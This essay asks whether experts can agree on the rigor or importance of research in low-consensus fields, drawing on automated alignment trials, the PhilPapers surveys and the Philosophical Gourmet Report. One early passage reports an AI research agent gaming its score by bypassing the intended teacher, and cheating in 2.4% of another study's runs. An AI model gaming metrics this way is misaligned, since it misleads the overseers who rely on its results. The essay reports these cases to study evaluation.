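# Agreement on rigor and agreement on importance in fields with little consensus

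## Four things experts can agree about

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Until recently, people did nearly all of this research. AI systems now do some of it, and people need a way to tell which results to accept.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an early trial in which the company gave nine copies of its AI model, Claude, the open problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a capable model when its only teacher is a weaker one. Scores ran from 0, if the stronger model did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000.

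Later in the year, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set similar agents to work on ten known faults of AI models, including deception and sycophancy (here, caving in to a user's mistaken belief). They also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison was uneven because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

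At such prices, more research can be produced than qualified people can read. Anthropic similarly concluded that the bottleneck could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. An alignment standard, as used here, is a rule by which people accept, reject or reward a piece of alignment research, whoever or whatever produced it. In both trials the standard was essentially a number, and even that had to be protected against cheating. One copy of Claude noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and discarded those runs.

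These were also the easy cases. Anthropic chose its problem because the problem has a single objective measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the same trial, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call it "outcome-gradable" and add that most current alignment research is not.

### How people judge different kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three broad domains by how people judge the work.

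In "number go up" domains, people ask whether some crisp quantitative measure improved. The weak-to-strong trial is one example, as is any attempt to lower a model's sycophancy rate on a fixed test.

In normal science, experts ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what it predicts. One of Carlsmith's alignment examples is a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more generally. Anyone who doubts the result can rerun the training, change the data, or test the predictions of a rival explanation. Carlsmith also includes mathematics in this domain because people have strong methods for checking it. He thinks humans have a fairly good record in normal science, with a lot of clear progress and consensus among recognized experts, and he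 credits experiment and formal checking for that.

Conceptual research has neither, so people judge it by thinking and arguing about it, and no answer arrives to correct them, at least not before they have to decide. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He also gives an example from alignment, the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues for "AI safety via debate", in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. He thinks it would have counted as empirical research if people could have tested it straight away. Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on the available checks, not on how abstract the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a giant conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could test its predictions.

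*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines conceptual questions in nearly the same way. They are questions where nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering arguments.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to avoid conceptual work by having the agents improve one number after another. Researchers can't safely test a very capable AI by putting it in a position to do serious harm, so they measure stand-ins, such as behavior on honesty tests. They then have to judge how much a good result reveals about the AI itself, and combine many such results into a safety assessment, an overall judgment of how likely the system is to be safe. Agents like those of Chen and colleagues can improve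 a model's deception score, but people still have to argue about whether the better score makes the next model trustworthy.

A standard for conceptual research cannot rest on a number or an experiment, so it has to rest on the judgment of people who know the field. Philosophy is the usual example of a low-consensus field, one whose recognized experts hold incompatible views on many of its central questions. A standard that required experts to agree that a conclusion is true would accept very little philosophy. But experts can agree on things other than whether a conclusion is true, and a standard might rest on one of those.

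### Competence, rigor, correctness and importance

Experts can agree about competence, which is whether a person or department does good work in general. They can also agree about the rigor, correctness, or importance of a single piece of work. Rigor is how well the work supports its claims, which requires explicit premises, sound inference or method, and no claim stronger than its support. Correctness is whether its conclusion is true. Importance is how much the work would matter for some stated end if it were correct, so a reader can consider a paper important but mistaken.

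Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper on whether AI systems that learn from very long tasks will resist shutdown. She defends four premises and shows that together they entail that the systems will resist. She claims only that each premise is more likely true than not and that the conclusion follows from the four. A careful reader checks the logic and finds no gap. The reader gives each premise a 70% chance of being true and treats the four as independent, so the chance that all of them hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The reader also knows of no other reason to expect the conclusion, and so judges the paper rigorous but its conclusion probably false. The paper is still important, because if its conclusion were true, developers would have to rethink a common way of training.

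Suppose another author describes a toy world with three states and two possible actions in each. He shows that two definitions of a "cautious" policy apply to the same policies in that world by checking all eight possible fixed policies (two choices in each of three states). His paper is rigorous and correct, but trivial, because nobody uses either definition and nothing in the toy world carries over to a real AI system.

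Two referees could agree completely that both papers are rigorous and still want opposite decisions, because one wants the journal to publish true conclusions and the other wants it to publish work that might change what developers do. Knowing who wrote the papers wouldn't help them either. The shutdown paper may come from one of the best researchers in the field, but good researchers often publish arguments with false premises.

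Some funders and journals already keep these judgments apart. Since January 2025, under the *Simplified Peer Review Framework* of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviewers of most research grants have scored importance and rigor separately. They no longer score the applicants' expertise, but say only whether it is sufficient for the proposed work. The aim is to limit how much the applicants' general scientific reputation influences the judgment of the proposal.

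The life-science journal eLife, which no longer accepts or rejects papers after review, gives its editors and reviewers one set of words to describe the significance of findings and another to describe the strength of the evidence. Its made-up examples include a "fundamental" discovery about how cells move with "inadequate" functional analyses, and a merely "useful" list of genes based on "solid" methods.

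The machine learning journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) relies heavily on rigor when judging papers. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* gives the most weight to accurate and convincing evidence for the claims, and authors who lack that evidence may claim less. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, editors should accept a paper that meets the criteria even if its significance is modest. TMLR might accept the toy-world paper if someone in its audience wanted to know the result.

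| | Competence | Rigor | Correctness | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (grant proposals) | sufficient, or gaps that reviewers must explain | scored 1–9, together with feasibility | no results yet | scored 1–9 |
| eLife (papers) | no scale | six grades, from inadequate to exceptional | no separate scale | five grades, from useful to landmark |
| TMLR (papers) | not a criterion | the main criterion | no separate question | some readers must be interested |

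The column for correctness is nearly empty. NIH reviewers cannot judge whether results are correct, because the applicants have not done the work yet. Journal reviewers can judge how well the evidence supports a conclusion, but it often becomes clear only later whether the conclusion is true. The other columns overlap more than they appear to. NIH asks reviewers to consider the rigor of the earlier research behind a proposal when they score its importance, and then to give a single score for overall impact.

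Judges can make similar distinctions about a single argument. Cooper and colleagues asked people with expertise in the subject to rate short critiques of philosophical positions. One position was an attempt to derive a moral "ought" from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique full marks for clarity and for centrality, meaning that it addressed the core of the argument. For correctness they gave it 0.2, 0 and 0 out of 1. The first premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, and the "ought" is introduced by the premise that all her beliefs are true.

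The raters could agree on this without settling whether anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is". Cooper and colleagues hold that this is typical of philosophy, where people find it easier to evaluate an argument than a final conclusion, especially when they consider the surrounding debate. They point out that few of the big debates have ever ended, but both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. Their scales are not fully separable. They advise against using centrality or strength alone, because it is ambiguous whether a critique succeeds or fails because of its centrality or its strength.

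### Agreement and accuracy

Judges agree when they give the same verdict, and they are accurate when the verdict is right. Suppose ten reviewers answer yes or no when asked whether a paper's conclusion is true. If they split five to five, half of them are right, whatever the truth is. If eight say yes, either eight are right or two are. If all ten say yes, either all are right or none is. Disagreement therefore limits how accurate the group can be. Greater agreement raises the maximum share of reviewers who can be right, but doesn't guarantee that more of them are.

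Bowkis and colleagues use a well-known case from physics in which experts agreed and were wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. They could recover from the mistake because hypotheses in physics are comparatively easy to test. In conceptual research, no such test is available when experts make their judgments. In alignment, a delay in finding the error could also be very harmful, since developers might deploy a dangerous system in the meantime.

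Bowkis and colleagues use separate terms for lack of agreement and lack of accuracy. A task is "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success, so reasonable experts may disagree about it. It is "hard to supervise" if human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, because it is hard to specify exactly what makes an answer right, but people do it very well. Deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a much more capable AI is probably both fuzzy and hard to supervise. If reviewers share a bias on such a question, they can all agree on a wrong answer.

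The authors also worry about research by AI. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors left in the systems' work will tend to be the ones human reviewers miss. If so, approval from ten reviewers is weaker evidence for an AI's paper than for a similar paper by a colleague.

Experts can also agree and still be wrong when they make the other judgments. Referees can all accept a flawed argument, and a whole profession can overrate a department. Agreement is still valuable, because when reviewers disagree about what meets a standard, whether a paper is accepted depends partly on who happens to review it.

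Philosophy is a natural test of whether experts can agree about which work is good while disagreeing about the answers. Carlsmith writes that it often has "a reasonable amount of consensus about what counts as top-quality work", though he finds even the remaining disagreement a reason for pessimism. "Good" could mean that the author is able, the argument is rigorous or the question is worth asking, and philosophers might well agree about one of these and disagree about another.

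## What the PhilPapers surveys show about agreement on conclusions

In 2009 and 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers used PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, to survey their colleagues' answers to philosophical questions.

In *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) report on the first survey. They wrote to all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, and 931 (47%) completed the survey. The departments were strong in analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in the English-speaking world, and all but seven were in English-speaking countries.

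Each of the 30 questions consisted of a topic and a few brief labels, such as "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could "accept" or "lean toward" one of the labels. They could also say that they were undecided, accepted both views or neither, found the question too unclear, or didn't know the issue well enough. The published percentages combine those who accept a view with those who only lean toward it, which makes respondents look more committed than they are. On the main theories of ethics, 68% of respondents accepted or leaned toward one of the three options, but only 25% accepted one.

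The second survey, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), was larger. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers worldwide who publish in English or work in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Everyone got 40 questions plus ten from a pool of 60, and could also answer the rest of the pool. This time respondents could endorse several answers to a question and count toward each, so some of the main percentages add up to more than 100. To measure change, Bourget and Chalmers used the 2009 counting method and included only the 648 respondents from 100 departments like those in the first survey. The table gives those figures for eight questions and paraphrases the labels that respondents saw.

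| Question | Answers, in order | 2009 (%) | 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we know that there is a world outside our minds? | yes / no / the world is mental / other | 82 / 5 / 4 / 9 | 83 / 4 / 4 / 9 |
| Do our best scientific theories describe reality? | yes / no / other | 75 / 12 / 13 | 74 / 11 / 16 |
| Does God exist? | no / yes / other | 73 / 15 / 13 | 74 / 13 / 13 |
| Do we have free will? | yes, even if the past fixes the future / yes, but only if it doesn't / no / other | 59 / 14 / 12 / 15 | 63 / 13 / 10 / 14 |
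| Is the mind physical? | yes / no / other | 57 / 27 / 16 | 57 / 26 / 17 |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | yes / no / other | 39 / 38 / 23 | 37 / 37 / 26 |
| What is the basis of ethics? | duties / consequences / virtues / other | 26 / 24 / 18 / 32 | 23 / 21 / 18 / 38 |
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes / take one / other | 31 / 21 / 47 | 31 / 20 / 49 |

The first three rows are unusual because in 2009 only one other question had an answer with more than 70% support. On that question, 71% thought we can know some things without relying on experience.

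In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, a predictor who is almost always right puts two boxes in front of you. One is open and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and you may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always get $1 million. Two-boxers reply that the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way. About half of the "other" answers in 2009 came from philosophers who said they didn't know the problem well enough. Another 13% of all respondents were undecided.

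Answers changed little in the eleven years between the surveys. The largest shift was a fall from 31% to 21% in support for the view that the standard for "knowing" something stays the same from one conversation to another. The leading answer changed on only two questions, and both had been close. Among people who took both surveys, support for most answers changed by less than two percentage points. Bourget and Chalmers think this tends to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds, although individual changes that cancel out could also produce a small net shift.

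The figures probably overstate how much philosophers disagree in general. Bourget and Chalmers say in *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey* that they looked for well-known questions with a standard set of rival views. Questions that philosophers settled long ago would rarely fit that description. They also concede that some labels, such as "empiricism" and "rationalism", have no agreed meaning, so two people who chose opposite labels may not really disagree. They kept the labels short because every longer version they tried risked biasing the answers and needed further clarification.

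### A ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement limits how many philosophers can be right, as it did with the ten reviewers in the earlier example. If the answers to a question exclude one another, at most one is true, so the share of respondents who are right is at most *s*, the share who gave the most common answer.

In the 2009 survey, 31.4% of respondents favored two-boxing on Newcomb's problem and 21.3% favored one-boxing, so at most 31.4% gave the right answer. That is a harsh way to count, because many of the others said they didn't know the problem. Among the philosophers who took a side, 59.6% were two-boxers, so at least 40% were wrong, and nearly 60% were if one-boxing is correct. Among all respondents to the 2020 survey who took a side, at most about 56% were right.

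Suppose a journal accepted papers on Newcomb's problem only if two referees believed the conclusion. If it drew the referees at random from the philosophers who took a side in the 2009 survey, they would agree about 52% of the time (0.596² + 0.404²), compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

Newcomb's problem is worse than most of the questions, but not by a great deal. Across all 30 questions in 2009, the leading answer had an average share of 48.5%. Even if the most popular answer was correct every time, the average respondent gave the correct answer to fewer than 15 of the 30. If only people who chose one of the listed answers count, the average ceiling is about 65%. (A few of the listed answers don't strictly exclude one another, so these averages are approximate.)

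### Do specialists agree more?

The average philosopher may not be a good judge of questions in decision theory, so Bourget and Chalmers compared specialists in each question's area with all other respondents, excluding "other" answers.

In the 2020 survey, specialists agreed more than other philosophers on some questions. In Newcomb's problem, 23% of decision theorists chose one box, compared with 46% of nonspecialists. In aesthetics, 75% of specialists thought aesthetic value was objective, compared with 53% of nonspecialists. On other questions, specialists agreed less. Among nonspecialists, 73% supported classical logic, compared with 54% of logicians. Similarly, 71% of nonspecialists favored the view that the standard for knowledge varies with context, while specialists in the theory of knowledge split almost evenly.

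The largest gap was in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying the arguments may have convinced the specialists, or people who already believe in God may be more likely to take up the subject.

The second explanation could account for the whole gap by itself, even if nobody changed their mind or learned anything from an argument. Imagine 1,000 philosophers, of whom 200 believe in God and 800 don't. Suppose 14% of the believers and 1% of the nonbelievers go into philosophy of religion. The field then has 28 believers and 8 nonbelievers, so 78% of its specialists believe in God, as in the survey. Among the remaining 964 philosophers, 172 (18%) believe, which is close to the real figure.

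Bourget and Chalmers say their data can't show whether specializing changes philosophers' views or their views lead them to specialize. Likewise, decision theorists may have learned why taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational, or people who find that answer obvious may be more drawn to decision theory. Finding out would require surveying the same people before and after they specialize. If people tend to enter a field because they already hold a view, agreement among its specialists is weak evidence for that view.

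### Chalmers on convergence

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) uses the 2009 results to argue that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on philosophy's big questions, such as how the mind relates to the body or whether we have free will. He grants that philosophy makes progress. By convergence he means increasing agreement over time on the questions that people considered big at the start. He counts it as "large" if it matches what mathematics and the natural sciences achieved over the same period.

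The argument's first premise is that philosophers have not converged to that degree on any answers, true or false. Its second is that if they haven't converged on answers, they haven't converged on true ones. The second premise could be false, although it looks trivial. If scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, philosophers could match scientists' modest convergence to the truth while agreeing much less overall. Chalmers thinks this is implausible, so the argument depends almost entirely on the first premise.

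Chalmers's evidence for that premise is suggestive but incomplete. The 2009 survey records disagreement at a single time, so it can't show whether views have converged. Chalmers admits he would need similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, and surveys of physicists and chemists as well. Instead, he compares two old lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 open problems, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, and philosophers have reached universal agreement on none of its problems. The lists aren't a perfect match, since Hilbert chose problems he hoped mathematicians could solve.

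Physics, psychology and economics all began as parts of philosophy and became separate fields once they had methods that could settle their questions. Chalmers accepts the objection that this partly explains why philosophy has less agreement than the sciences. But the new fields often didn't answer the original philosophical question. Psychology, for example, has not settled how the mind relates to the body. Their departure also doesn't explain why new methods settled some questions and not others. Chalmers's own, partial explanation is that opponents of a philosophical argument can nearly always reject one of its premises with few drawbacks.

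A more promising reply, which Chalmers accepts, is that philosophers do converge on smaller results, many of them refutations. Philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. For example, someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock doesn't seem to know what time it is. Chalmers cites the rejection of the old definition as an example of large convergence.

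The 2020 survey makes that example look weaker. When Bourget and Chalmers asked for the correct analysis of knowledge, 24% of respondents accepted or leaned toward "justified true belief". Among specialists in the theory of knowledge who chose one of the listed answers, 20% did. Some may have read the label as a rough description rather than a full definition. Even so, the best-known refutation in modern philosophy seems to have about as much support as atheism or scientific realism, and less than a settled result in physics would.

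Philosophers also converge on conditional claims, which connect one view to another without implying that either is true. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree that if a rational choice depends only on what the choice can still cause, you should take both boxes, but they disagree about whether that condition holds. A referee can check such a claim without taking a side on Newcomb's problem, so a paper limited to such claims has a better chance of convincing both camps.

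Another reply is to look for agreement in smaller groups. The London School of Economics' summary of a 2026 paper, *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, suggests that progress may take place in small research communities rather than in the profession as a whole. That may well be true, but a research community can agree because of who joined it, as the example of philosophers of religion shows.

### Judgments of quality

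The claim being tested is that philosophers disagree about the answers but agree about which work is good. The surveys support the first part, but they can't support the second because neither asked respondents to judge the quality of a paper, a philosopher or a department.

Two questions from the 2020 survey come close to measuring whether philosophers agree on how good an argument is. One asked which argument for the existence of God is strongest. The most popular choice, the argument that the universe must have a first cause or ultimate explanation, got 21%, and the argument from apparent design got 18%. The other asked for the strongest response to skepticism about the external world, and no response got more than 23%. Philosophers don't agree on which of these arguments is best, but they might still agree on how good each one is. If five arguments are about equally strong, people whose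 ratings of them nearly match can easily disagree about which is strongest.

Respondents also said which philosophical methods they considered most useful or important. Most (71%) supported conceptual analysis, the attempt to clarify concepts such as knowledge or causation, and 12% rejected it. They were split on experimental philosophy, which often uses surveys or experiments to study people's philosophical judgments, with 33% supporting it and 36% rejecting it. This split could make it hard for philosophers to agree on the quality of a paper that uses the method, though a philosopher who thinks little of a method may still recognize when it is used carefully.

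Both surveys asked which dead philosophers respondents identified with, and Hume, Aristotle and Kant were the most common answers each time. The question is about influence and allegiance, so a follower of Hume may well think that Kant was the better philosopher.

In his paper on progress, Chalmers says that many philosophers can agree that an argument is good if its premises have support that doesn't depend too closely on the conclusion, even when they disagree about whether it is ultimately persuasive. Carlsmith similarly remarks that philosophers have a reasonable amount of consensus about top-quality work. Both are reporting an impression of what their colleagues think and offer no data. There is some evidence on how accurate such impressions are.

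As soon as the 2009 survey closed, Bourget and Chalmers ran a metasurvey, asking philosophers to predict its results. The 216 participants, from the same 99 departments, estimated what percentage of their colleagues would choose each answer to each question. Their estimates were off by an average of 15 percentage points, excluding "other" answers. On a question with two answers, an error of that size could mean predicting an even split when the actual split was 65–35.

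Some of the errors were shared. On average, the philosophers expected 68% of their colleagues to say that aesthetic value is subjective, but only 46% did. They expected an even split on whether some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean, but 71% said that some are. Their average estimate for Newcomb's problem was almost exactly right, although individual estimates were off by about 16 points.

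On 23 of the 30 questions, philosophers underestimated the support for the leading view. If they also underestimate agreement about quality, they may agree about it even more than Chalmers and Carlsmith think. But impressions can't settle the matter when they can be off by 15 points in either direction. Better evidence would come from asking many philosophers to judge the same people or papers and comparing their answers.

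## Whether philosophers agree on who does good work

The Philosophical Gourmet Report ranks philosophy graduate programs in the English-speaking world every few years by having several hundred philosophers rate the same list of departments. According to its *Description of the Report*, raters see the names of each department's faculty, but not the name of the university, and score the faculty's overall quality from 0 (inadequate for a PhD program) to 5 (distinguished). For the latest edition, in October 2024, the editors invited about 550 philosophers to rate 89 departments, and 239 (43%) completed at least part of the survey.

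A score is mostly a judgment of competence, since raters never assess a particular paper. But the editors also ask raters to consider how many areas of philosophy a department covers, and each rater decides how much that counts.

### Healy's analysis

The most detailed evidence of agreement comes from the 2006 edition, in which 269 philosophers rated up to 99 departments. Brian Leiter, who created the ranking, gave the sociologist Kieran Healy the individual scores without the raters' names. In *Greetings, Philosophers*, Healy estimated how much each department's average might have changed with a different sample of ratings. The departments fell into bands: a top three, then three or four more, then a group around the top ten, and a difference of 0.1 points often meant little.

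The raters included many specialists in ethics, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind, and far fewer in some other areas. If they favored departments strong in their own specialty, the ranking would depend on whom the editors invited. To test whether they did, Healy took the raters who were eligible to judge ethics, averaged their overall scores for each department, and ranked the departments by those averages. He then did the same with the philosophers of mind, the metaphysicians, the specialists in seventeenth-century philosophy and so on.

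Raters from different specialties largely agreed about the top seven or eight departments. New York University was in the top five in every specialty's ratings. Disagreement grew between about tenth and twentieth place, was greatest in the middle and lower middle of the table, and shrank again among the bottom 20. The Australian National University usually made the top 20, but raters in one specialty would have put it as low as 40th.

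Some of the movement in the middle of the rankings probably occurs because many departments there have nearly the same score, so a small change in one department's average can move it past several others. Some specialties also had fewer than ten raters, so one or two unusual opinions could have a large effect.

*Ratings and Field Position* also divides the raters by the rank of their own departments, into five equal groups plus a sixth for people whose departments were not in the survey. The groups put the departments in nearly the same order, with hardly any variation in the top eight or nine. However, raters from the lowest-ranked fifth of departments consistently gave higher scores than raters from the top fifth. They agreed about which departments were better, but not about how good a department had to be to deserve a 4. This would be a problem at a journal, where referees have to decide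 whether a paper is good enough, not just whether it is better than another.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Leiter wrote on his blog, Leiter Reports (2014), that Healy's work had shown the ranking to be sound. The philosopher Brian Bruya (2015), in *Appearance and Reality in the Philosophical Gourmet Report*, cites the same work as evidence that philosophers in different specialties disagree widely about most departments. Leiter is right about the top-ranked departments, and Bruya has a point about those in the middle.

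### Who the raters are

Healy could measure agreement only among the philosophers who took part. Healy (2012) reports in *about the raters* that most of them worked at departments with average or above-average scores, and that a large share came from the top ten departments. About a quarter of the 2024 raters earned their doctorates at Oxford, Princeton or Harvard. Roughly half of the people the editors invite have rated departments before, and advisory board members nominate the rest.

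Bruya compares this procedure to a snowball. Leiter picked the first raters, and later raters came in through people he had already chosen, so any bias in the original selection could spread. In the 2011 edition, the number of raters associated with a department accounted for 61% of the variation in departments' scores, even though raters may not score their own employer or the department that trained them. Bruya considers it circular to defend this pattern by saying that the best departments supply the best judges, because the only evidence about which departments are best comes from those same judges. Size could also explain part of the pattern, since large departments employ and train more philosophers and may earn higher scores for their breadth.

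Healy compared raters by employer and found that those at lower-ranked departments produced the same order as those at top departments. This answers one version of the objection, that people at top departments were simply promoting one another. But the same organizers had selected both groups of raters. Bruya estimates that the United States has about 6,000 philosophy professors, most of them at colleges without a PhD program, and very few of those take part. Several of the best-known American departments for continental philosophy, which draws mainly on French and German thinkers of the last two centuries, do not appear in the overall ranking.

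The raters' opinions may not be independent either. In 2006 the median rater scored 77 departments. Bruya cautiously estimates that a department with a graduate program has twelve philosophers, which makes more than 900 people to judge. Nobody knows the work of 900 philosophers well, so raters must judge many of them by reputation, and they pick up reputations from the same journals, conferences and colleagues. If 200 raters have all heard that a department is excellent, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had read its members' work.

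Bruya suggests a way to rely more on what raters know first-hand. The editors also collect scores for specialties such as ancient philosophy or the philosophy of physics, mostly from people who work in or near those fields. Bruya ranked American departments by the sum of their specialty scores from 2011. NYU stayed first, and six of the top eight departments remained in the top eight, but the average department moved four places. Notre Dame rose from 18th to fourth, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fell from seventh to 14th.

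The two rankings partly measure different things. A sum rewards departments that cover many specialties, and Bruya concedes that the sum depends on how one divides philosophy into specialties. MIT may have fallen because it covers fewer of them, even if everyone agrees that its philosophers are excellent.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas (2009), a longtime fan of the ranking, defends it more modestly, as the best available guide to departments' reputations among mainstream, research-active philosophers in the English-speaking world. Healy's results suggest that these philosophers agree about reputations, at least for the top departments, but don't show whether the reputations are deserved.

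### Good work or important subjects

Healy had earlier described philosophy as a "high consensus field". He meant that philosophers agree about reputations, even if they disagree about the answers to philosophical questions. In 2005 Thomas Hurka, an ethicist at the University of Toronto who sat on the ranking's advisory board, asked what the consensus was about. His comments started a discussion on Leiter Reports, *Is “Relatively High Consensus” in Philosophy a Good Thing?* Hurka assumed that people rate a department highly because its members do high-quality work or because they work on important subjects. If so, agreement about departments rests partly on agreement about which subjects matter.

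Suppose the philosophers in two departments are equally careful, but one department works on metaphysics and the other on medieval logic. If every rater thinks metaphysics matters more, they may all rank the first department higher. A student would be wrong to conclude from this agreement that the first department does more rigorous work.

The 2006 results fit this suspicion. Bruya points out that the Australian National University ranked above Harvard with no visible strength in any of five areas of the history of philosophy. Georgetown, which was strong in history, ethics and political philosophy but not in metaphysics and related areas, came 57th. Healy observed that MIT and the Australian National University were strong in the areas most closely tied to overall reputation. Those areas may simply attract the ablest philosophers. But historians of philosophy may also be deferring to a hierarchy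 of specialties in which their own ranks low, and Healy's comparison of specialties can't rule that out.

Hurka himself worried that shared views about importance could make philosophers less original. He had spent about ten years reading ethics submissions for the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* and was struck by how many addressed the same few topics. Other participants replied with lists of the varied courses at Princeton and Rutgers. Hurka answered that he meant the range of topics within each specialty, which a course list wouldn't show.

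Jason Stanley, a philosopher of language, replied that popular topics are usually popular for good reasons. One of his examples was vagueness, the problem of words like "bald" that seem to have no sharp boundary. Michael Dummett was interested in vague statements because they seemed the clearest cases of statements that are neither true nor false. Timothy Williamson held that there is always a fact of the matter, so he had to explain how there could be a fact about exactly who is bald. Vagueness attracted attention because a much larger dispute seemed to depend on it. Another participant was less charitable about fashions and thought we usually learn more from them about philosophers than about the problems, which seldom change.

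The reply most relevant to rigor came from a philosopher of biology, who could think of many cases in which others in the field immediately recognized original work as good. He suspected that philosophers would still agree about quality if they worked on a wider range of topics, because they agree fairly well on what makes a method good or bad. Chalmers and Carlsmith believe this too, but it is again an impression. A better test would be whether philosophers agree about the quality of careful papers on subjects that few of them care about.

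Hurka didn't think consensus was bad on balance, and said he wouldn't want to work in a field with little of it, such as continental philosophy. A participant who had worked in that tradition called its lack of agreement on problems and approaches "an intellectual disaster". He thought debates in analytic philosophy make progress because people agree on which topics matter and share standards of argument. Since he credited both kinds of agreement, we can't tell from his experience how much either would help without the other.

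### Funding panels and harsh reviews

For her book *How Professors Think*, the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied twelve American funding panels in the humanities and social sciences. She drew on 81 interviews with panelists and program officers and sat in on three of the panels, according to *How Quality Is Recognized by Peer Review Panels* (Lamont and Guetzkow, 2016). In an interview that Harry (2009) quotes in *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Lamont calls philosophy a "problem discipline" and says program officers see it that way too. She says philosophers argue so much that panels struggle to agree on how good a philosophy proposal is, and that panelists from other fields are hard to win over.

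These panels mixed disciplines, so much of the conflict was between philosophers and everyone else. Philosophers doubted that outsiders were qualified to judge their work, and outsiders often dismissed the philosophers' opinions as misplaced superiority. Lamont (2009), in *Disciplinary pecking order, what defines theory, what is a philosopher*, accepts that philosophy may have looked isolated because the panels were made up of humanists and social scientists, while many analytic philosophers have closer ties to cognitive psychology, linguistics or legal theory. She adds that panelists singled philosophers out for failing to explain why their research was significant, which is a complaint about importance that could apply even to a flawless argument.

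Still, historians faced the same kind of panel and won the most awards in the competitions Lamont studied. She credits this partly to their shared sense of good craftsmanship, which is close to the agreement that others claim for philosophy. Historians also write well, and outsiders find their subjects easier to follow, which may have helped.

Philosophers might not agree more on a panel made up only of philosophers. Lamont and Guetzkow describe a comparison with four Finnish panels, none of them in philosophy. Panelists deferred to one another less when they all came from one discipline, because their expertise overlapped and no one could claim final authority. A lone philosopher on a mixed panel may get her way on a philosophy proposal because nobody else feels able to contradict her, while three philosophers might argue about it.

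Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, come closer to observing how philosophers judge philosophy. They analyzed 423 reviews of 221 papers that philosophers and psychologists had submitted to the Cognitive Science Society's 2007 conference. Reviewers tended to be from the same discipline as the papers they reviewed. Two coders graded the positive and negative comments in each review. The two fields didn't differ significantly in how much praise and criticism their reviews contained, but 13% of the philosophy reviews included inflammatory remarks, compared with 7% of the psychology reviews. The conference rejected 41% of the philosophy papers and 20% of the psychology papers.

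The gap in rejections could mean that philosophers apply stricter standards, or that the philosophy papers were weaker. It doesn't mean that philosophers disagree more, because two reviewers can both be scathing about the same paper. Lee and Schunn measured tone, not how often reviewers of the same paper reached the same verdict. About 63% of the editors of general philosophy journals they surveyed said they sometimes decide based on a single review. In those cases nobody finds out whether a second reviewer would have agreed.

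### Whether expertise makes judgments more reliable

Even if philosophers agree about who is competent, the people they respect may not be reliable judges. One sign of reliability is that irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions, don't change a person's answers. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) describes an experiment in which philosophers and two comparison groups judged several moral puzzles in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of the other groups.

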